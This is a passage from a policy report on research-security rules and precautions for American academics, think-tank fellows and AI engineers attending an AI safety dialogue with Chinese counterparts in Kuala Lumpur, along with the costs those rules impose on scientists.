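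Britain relies more on advice. Its Trusted Research campaign is run by the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a part of MI5 that replaced the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) in 2023. In February 2026 the Department for Education added guidance on covert interference in universities, *Protecting UK higher education from foreign interference*. It lists reasons why a foreign state might target someone, such as being an authority on "technology governance" or having access to policymakers. These reasons fit think-tank fellows better than they fit most academics, but the department wrote the guidance for universities.

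Canada has a binding rule for grant applications in sensitive fields, including AI. Since May 2024, *Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern*, a policy from the industry and science ministry (ISED), has barred anyone working on such a grant from having ties to, or support from, a laboratory connected to a foreign military or security service that could threaten Canada. The government has published lists of the sensitive fields and of about a hundred research organisations, and its *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) confirms that the policy covers university applications to the main federal funding bodies. The policy governs who works on a grant, so a Toronto professor could still attend a two-day dialogue with a scientist from a listed laboratory.

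Australian universities and government agencies wrote joint guidelines in 2019 and revised them in 2021. Under these guidelines, each university is responsible for judging its own risks and asking staff in exposed positions about their foreign ties. The Council of the European Union adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security in May 2024. It names no countries and asks member states to set up advisory services for researchers. The table shows what each system would mean for the three guests if they worked under it.

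| Country | Professor | Think-tank fellow | Company engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Disclosure forms, training and limits on partners, through grants and the university | Usually nothing, unless the fellow holds a security clearance | Usually nothing beyond the employer's rules |
| United Kingdom | Detailed advice on travel and conferences | No guidance of their own, though the university advice fits | Separate voluntary advice for industry |
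| Canada | A ban on certain affiliations for grants in sensitive fields | Nothing | Nothing |
| Australia | Checks by the university, more for staff in exposed positions | Nothing | Nothing |
| European Union | Whatever the member state and the university adopt | Little, unless the think tank does publicly funded research | Little |

The fellow would have much greater obligations with a security clearance. Since 2017, Americans with clearances have had to report private foreign trips in advance, and to report contact with anyone they know or suspect works for a foreign intelligence service. There is plainly reason to ask whether the CICIR researcher does. But many former officials give up their clearances when they leave government, and no comparable system covers them after that.

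The rules for the engineer depend almost entirely on the company. Leading AI developers publish frameworks for managing dangerous models. These cover the protection of model weights and sometimes the risk of dishonest employees, but contain little about foreign travel or what an employee may discuss at an unofficial meeting. Internal rules may be much stricter, but a dialogue's organisers would have to ask about them.

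### Checking the other guests

The professor's university would probably start by comparing the guest list with government lists. On 8 July 2026 NSF announced plans to bar the use of its funds for research with "restricted entities" (organisations on several American blacklists) or their employees. Under NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, senior scientists on a grant would also have to give up any position at such an organisation and any research money from it. RPI's *General Research Security Requirements*, advice from an engineering university in New York State, cites twelve frequently changing lists and tells staff to ask the security office instead of checking them themselves.

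Tsinghua's case shows how quickly a check against these lists can go out of date. The university was not on them in July, according to 华侨网's *损人不利己！美国NSF推新规，“几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a report in the journal Science. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reported that by 1 August the Pentagon had expanded its own research blacklist to include some of China's most prominent universities. An organiser who had cleared every Chinese guest in July would have needed to check them all again.

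The NSF ban was still a proposal in early December. NSF revised the surrounding grant rules in October after receiving more than 3,000 comments, and in *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), FASEB thanked the agency for dropping several unpopular changes. But *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that universities and scientific societies were still asking for changes to the restrictions on foreign partners.

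Nobody outside NSF knows exactly what "collaboration" will mean. The Science report raised the question of whether it might include open conversation at a conference. The University of Kentucky told its researchers that NSF seemed to be taking a broad view that might include writing papers together. If the professor and the military university's scientist only discuss red lines for two days, it is hard to see a link to the professor's grant. A problem would arise if they agreed over lunch to write a paper about a testing method that NSF had funded. Even without such a paper, a cautious university might advise the professor not to attend until NSF clarifies the term.

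Chinese critics object to the lists themselves. In *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, 胡 (2026) points out that the US government drew up several of them for other purposes, such as keeping Chinese firms out of the American military's supply chain. The criticism is fair when applied to a dialogue, because a trade blacklist can help a university avoid paying for a rival's military research but does not reliably show whether a particular guest collects intelligence.

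ISED similarly warns that partners who are not on Canada's list may still present risks, and it encourages universities to look into all of them. For the Kuala Lumpur meeting, this would mean reading each guest's recent publications, looking up their previous jobs, finding out who funds the host and asking the organisers about anyone whose name they have withheld. These checks might take a few hours per guest. They would identify the CICIR researcher at once, but probably not someone from an institute as obscure as BIETA was before 2025.

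The British Department for Education's guidance separates legitimate influence, which is open, from interference, which is deceptive, corrupt or coercive. If the CICIR researcher openly represents an MSS institute and argues for Beijing's position, that is legitimate influence, which is normal in international relations. Hiding the connection or offering the fellow money for gossip about the White House would be interference.

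### Agreeing what to say and telling employers

Each of the Americans needs to know before leaving what they may talk about. CPNI's *Countries and Conferences* tells travelling academics to be clear about which areas of research they can discuss, and to make sure that any payment for attending does not break their university's rules or create a conflict of interest. The University of Manchester's *Attending conferences* extends the advice about research topics to people who are not giving a talk. That is sensible, because answers in informal conversation can't be reviewed beforehand the way a speaker's slides can.

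American disclosure forms mainly cover foreign posts and research funding, and NSF has generally not asked applicants to list a free trip to a workshop. The professor could still email the university with the names of the host, the other guests and whoever is paying. Doing so would protect the professor more than any secret. Charles Lieber was convicted of lying about his Chinese contract, and a trip the university already knows about is much harder to portray later as hidden.

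The engineer has a harder problem, because a company may consider something secret that an employee thinks is harmless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, later said the company had objected to his sharing a safety document with three outside researchers. He said he had checked it for sensitive material first, and that the part OpenAI called confidential was a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. This is only his account, but the question of when a company expects AGI would come up naturally at an AI safety dialogue, and many engineers would answer without considering whether the information was confidential.

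The engineer should agree on limits with the company's security staff before the trip, using the actual agenda. They could agree that she may discuss anything in the company's published safety reports, but not unreleased models, computing plans, the results of failed experiments or colleagues' areas of work. The choice of agenda topics, which Guest and Williams and others have studied, makes these limits easier to set, but she still needs to agree on them with security staff.

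The fellow knows which officials disagree with each other, who is about to leave and what a former colleague said last week. He has no research data to protect, and hardly any research-security guidance covers the kind of knowledge he does have. A workable rule for him might be to give his own opinions freely and never repeat what a serving official told him in private.

### Laptops, phones and passwords

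To guard against the kind of hotel-room copying in the Xu Yanjun case, CPNI suggests asking the university's IT department for a "clean" device that holds only what the trip requires, and perhaps buying a cheap pay-as-you-go phone. It also recommends encrypting the device, updating its software, turning off automatic Wi-Fi connections and enabling remote wiping in case a phone is lost. University of Aberdeen staff can borrow a travel laptop free of charge, according to the university's *Security When Working Overseas*.

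If someone copies the contents of the professor's borrowed laptop, they get only the agenda and three published papers. That protection disappears if the professor uses the laptop to log in to the university's main file server. NPSA's *Implementation Scenario Videos*, which the agency says it based on real events, include the case of a semiconductor researcher at a British university who went home to an authoritarian country and was not allowed to return. Two weeks later, the university found that somebody there had used the researcher's login to download sensitive data. It could not establish whether the researcher had helped willingly, had acted under pressure or had had the password stolen by a hacker.

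The lesson for the Kuala Lumpur meeting is to restrict the engineer's account as well as her machine. Her company could block her access to internal systems for the week and give her a temporary email address. This would be inconvenient, but most people can manage without their files for two days. It would also protect her, since nobody can force her to open an account that does not work.

A meeting in Malaysia avoids some of the dangers of one in China, where the authorities control the airport and the hotel. *Newsline Research Security*, a Canadian university's weekly digest, listed the detention of an American seismologist in China among the events of one week in July (Dabboor, 2026). CPNI advises travellers to ask how a country protects academic freedom and whether officials there might misunderstand their work, and to keep reviewing the answers until they leave. But Chinese intelligence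 officers can travel to Kuala Lumpur too, so participants still need the clean laptop in a third country.

### Conversations at the meeting

On the first evening, the Chinese company engineer remarks to his American counterpart that testing a new model for cyberattacks must take her company several months. She knows it takes nine days. People like to correct mistakes about their own work, and a questioner can exploit this by making a wrong guess on purpose. He may be doing that or just making conversation, and she cannot tell which.

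CPNI recommends being "polite but firm" if someone presses for more. The University of Aberdeen's advice is stricter: everything staff say in talks and conversations should already be in the public domain. The engineer can follow this rule without judging anyone's motives. If she can't remember where her company published the nine-day figure, she doesn't mention it. She might say that she sticks to published work at these meetings and then ask how his company does it. It helps if she has said the same thing earlier about something trivial, so that nobody infers anything from her refusal.

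The Aberdeen rule would ruin the meeting if everyone applied it to every subject, because participants come to hear opinions and reactions they can't find in print. The professor could reasonably say that a published test seems badly designed, though no paper has made that criticism. The rule makes more sense if participants apply it strictly to unpublished facts about AI systems and the people who build them, and loosely to opinions about policy.

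Later the CICIR researcher asks the fellow who will lead the next round of official AI talks for Washington. Under British and American guidance, the fellow should notice the question, answer using only public information, and write down the question that evening. He doesn't need to end the conversation, because he came to discuss official policy with a knowledgeable Chinese researcher, and he may learn something from which name the researcher suggests.

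### The email three weeks later

Suppose a colleague of one of the Chinese guests writes to the professor after the meeting, praising the professor's comments and offering a fee to lecture in Nanjing. Several of the recruitment cases began with a similar invitation, though most such invitations are genuine.

NPSA's scenario about an overseas lecture shows how such a visit can go wrong without any theft. A British professor of advanced materials, which have uses in stealth aircraft, lectures at a partner's university. A representative of the foreign science ministry gets into the question session, asks for a private meeting and says that the ministry wants to copy the professor's research and laboratory. The professor, who is bound by a confidentiality agreement with a defence company, gives away no details but agrees to advise the ministry on its facilities for travel expenses and an initial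 £5,000. British customs officials, who enforce export controls, later call the professor in to explain.

The professor in that story kept the secrets and still entered a paid relationship with a foreign government. Training focused on not revealing data might not have prevented this. A rule requiring participants to tell their employer before accepting paid work from anyone they met at a dialogue would have been more useful.

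Where to report an approach depends on the guest. The American professor can go to the university's research security office, and FBI regional offices have had staff who deal with universities since 2019. In Britain the first official contact is the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team, which academics normally reach through a designated person at their university. The UK government's *Intelligence agencies provide briefings on foreign interference* announced another route in February 2026, on the day the head of MI5 briefed leaders of more than 70 universities. Only senior leaders can use it, so a lecturer would have to persuade one to report the approach. The engineer can tell her company's security team. The fellow's think tank may have thirty employees and no security staff, in which case he would have to decide for himself whether to call the FBI.

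Reporting every contact would be useless because a dialogue exists to create contacts, but some behaviour is more telling. NPSA says that a reliable research partner should not hide an affiliation from a researcher's employer or ask the researcher to hide it. It also considers a partner's insistence that no contract is necessary a warning sign. An offer of money for unpublished information, a pattern the Five Eyes agencies described in June 2026, deserves a report even if the sum is small.

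### Whether the precautions work

There is very little evidence either way. In 2019, NSF asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, to study research security. JASON accepted that some foreign researchers had broken the rules, but found that the scale and scope of the problem "remain poorly defined". It recommended treating an undisclosed foreign commitment much like other breaches of research integrity, and advised against new controls on fundamental research.

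In a second report for NSF in March 2024, JASON recommended judging projects individually as they arise instead of maintaining a long list of sensitive fields. It also urged caution before restricting who could take part in a project. NSF announced a similar approach that June, with a review process called TRUST that began with proposals on quantum technology. The 2026 ban does not allow case-by-case judgement of projects with restricted organisations, because NSF wrote that reducing their risk was "not sufficient". NSF cited the government's existing judgements about those organisations and consistency with Pentagon policy, but gave no figures for what had leaked from the projects it had funded.

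Official measures of success mostly count activity. NPSA's *Trusted Research* reports that 84 per cent of research organisations surveyed had begun to adapt their processes. According to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026), the Pentagon announced in October 2026 that universities had "fully mitigated" the links it had found between them and organisations on its blacklist. China's commerce ministry replied that Washington was forcing American universities to take sides. Ending a relationship shows that a university complied, but not that the relationship had leaked anything or that the Chinese partner couldn't get the same knowledge elsewhere.

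Better evidence would be hard to collect. Suppose one trip in 200 leads to a serious leak, and training halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to follow about 9,400 trips by trained people and 9,400 by untrained people. All the AI dialogues ever held would not provide that many trips, and researchers would also have to find out about every leak.

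A borrowed laptop and an hour's briefing are worth having even if they prevent very little, because they take very little money or time. A ban on partners needs stronger evidence, because the dialogue loses something valuable each time the ban keeps a partner out.

### What they cost

The direct costs are modest for a government. NSF is spending $67 million over five years on the SECURE Center and a related risk-analysis service, and Britain set aside £3 million for its 2026 measures. Universities also pay for staff who check forms and screen partners.

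Scientists suffer the greater harm, and the best-known evidence comes from the China Initiative, the US Department of Justice's 2018–2022 programme to counter Chinese economic espionage. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because many of the others were in China. Several prosecutions of academics over undisclosed ties collapsed, including that of Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

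Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22 and published the results in 2023. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had won federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the true shares could be lower. The researchers also found that more scientists of Chinese descent left American institutions after 2018, though the pandemic and better jobs in China probably contributed.

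A University of Pennsylvania study found that fewer Chinese scientists were coming to the United States and staying, and that ethnically Chinese scientists already there had become 2 to 6 per cent less productive, R&D World reported. The researchers attributed the lost productivity to tension between the two countries, of which security rules are only a part. Joint US–China papers fell by 20 per cent between 2017 and 2024, according to a report that 胡 cites from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy.

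Fear of security officials also affects people who have done nothing suspicious. The Star's *Will China travel hurt US students’ careers?* (2026) reported that some American students avoid studying in China because they worry it could make it harder to get a security clearance later. If they stay away, fewer of the next generation of think-tank fellows will be able to recognise an odd question from a Chinese institute.

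These harms can also make the precautions less effective, because reporting works only if people believe that the office they report to will treat them fairly. The 2024 White House guidelines tell agencies to make sure that security programmes do not single out researchers by race or national origin, and universities must certify that they have safeguards. But these assurances may not persuade a scientist who watched a colleague lose two years to a failed prosecution.

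Suppose the professor invited to Kuala Lumpur was born in Shanghai. Reporting the Nanjing invitation might help the FBI, but it would also link the professor's name to Chinese intelligence in a file. The professor might delete the email and say nothing, or decide in January that the meeting isn't worth the trouble. A professor who withdrew would politely cite a teaching commitment to the organisers, and the American side would lose the only person at the table who could follow the conversation in both languages.
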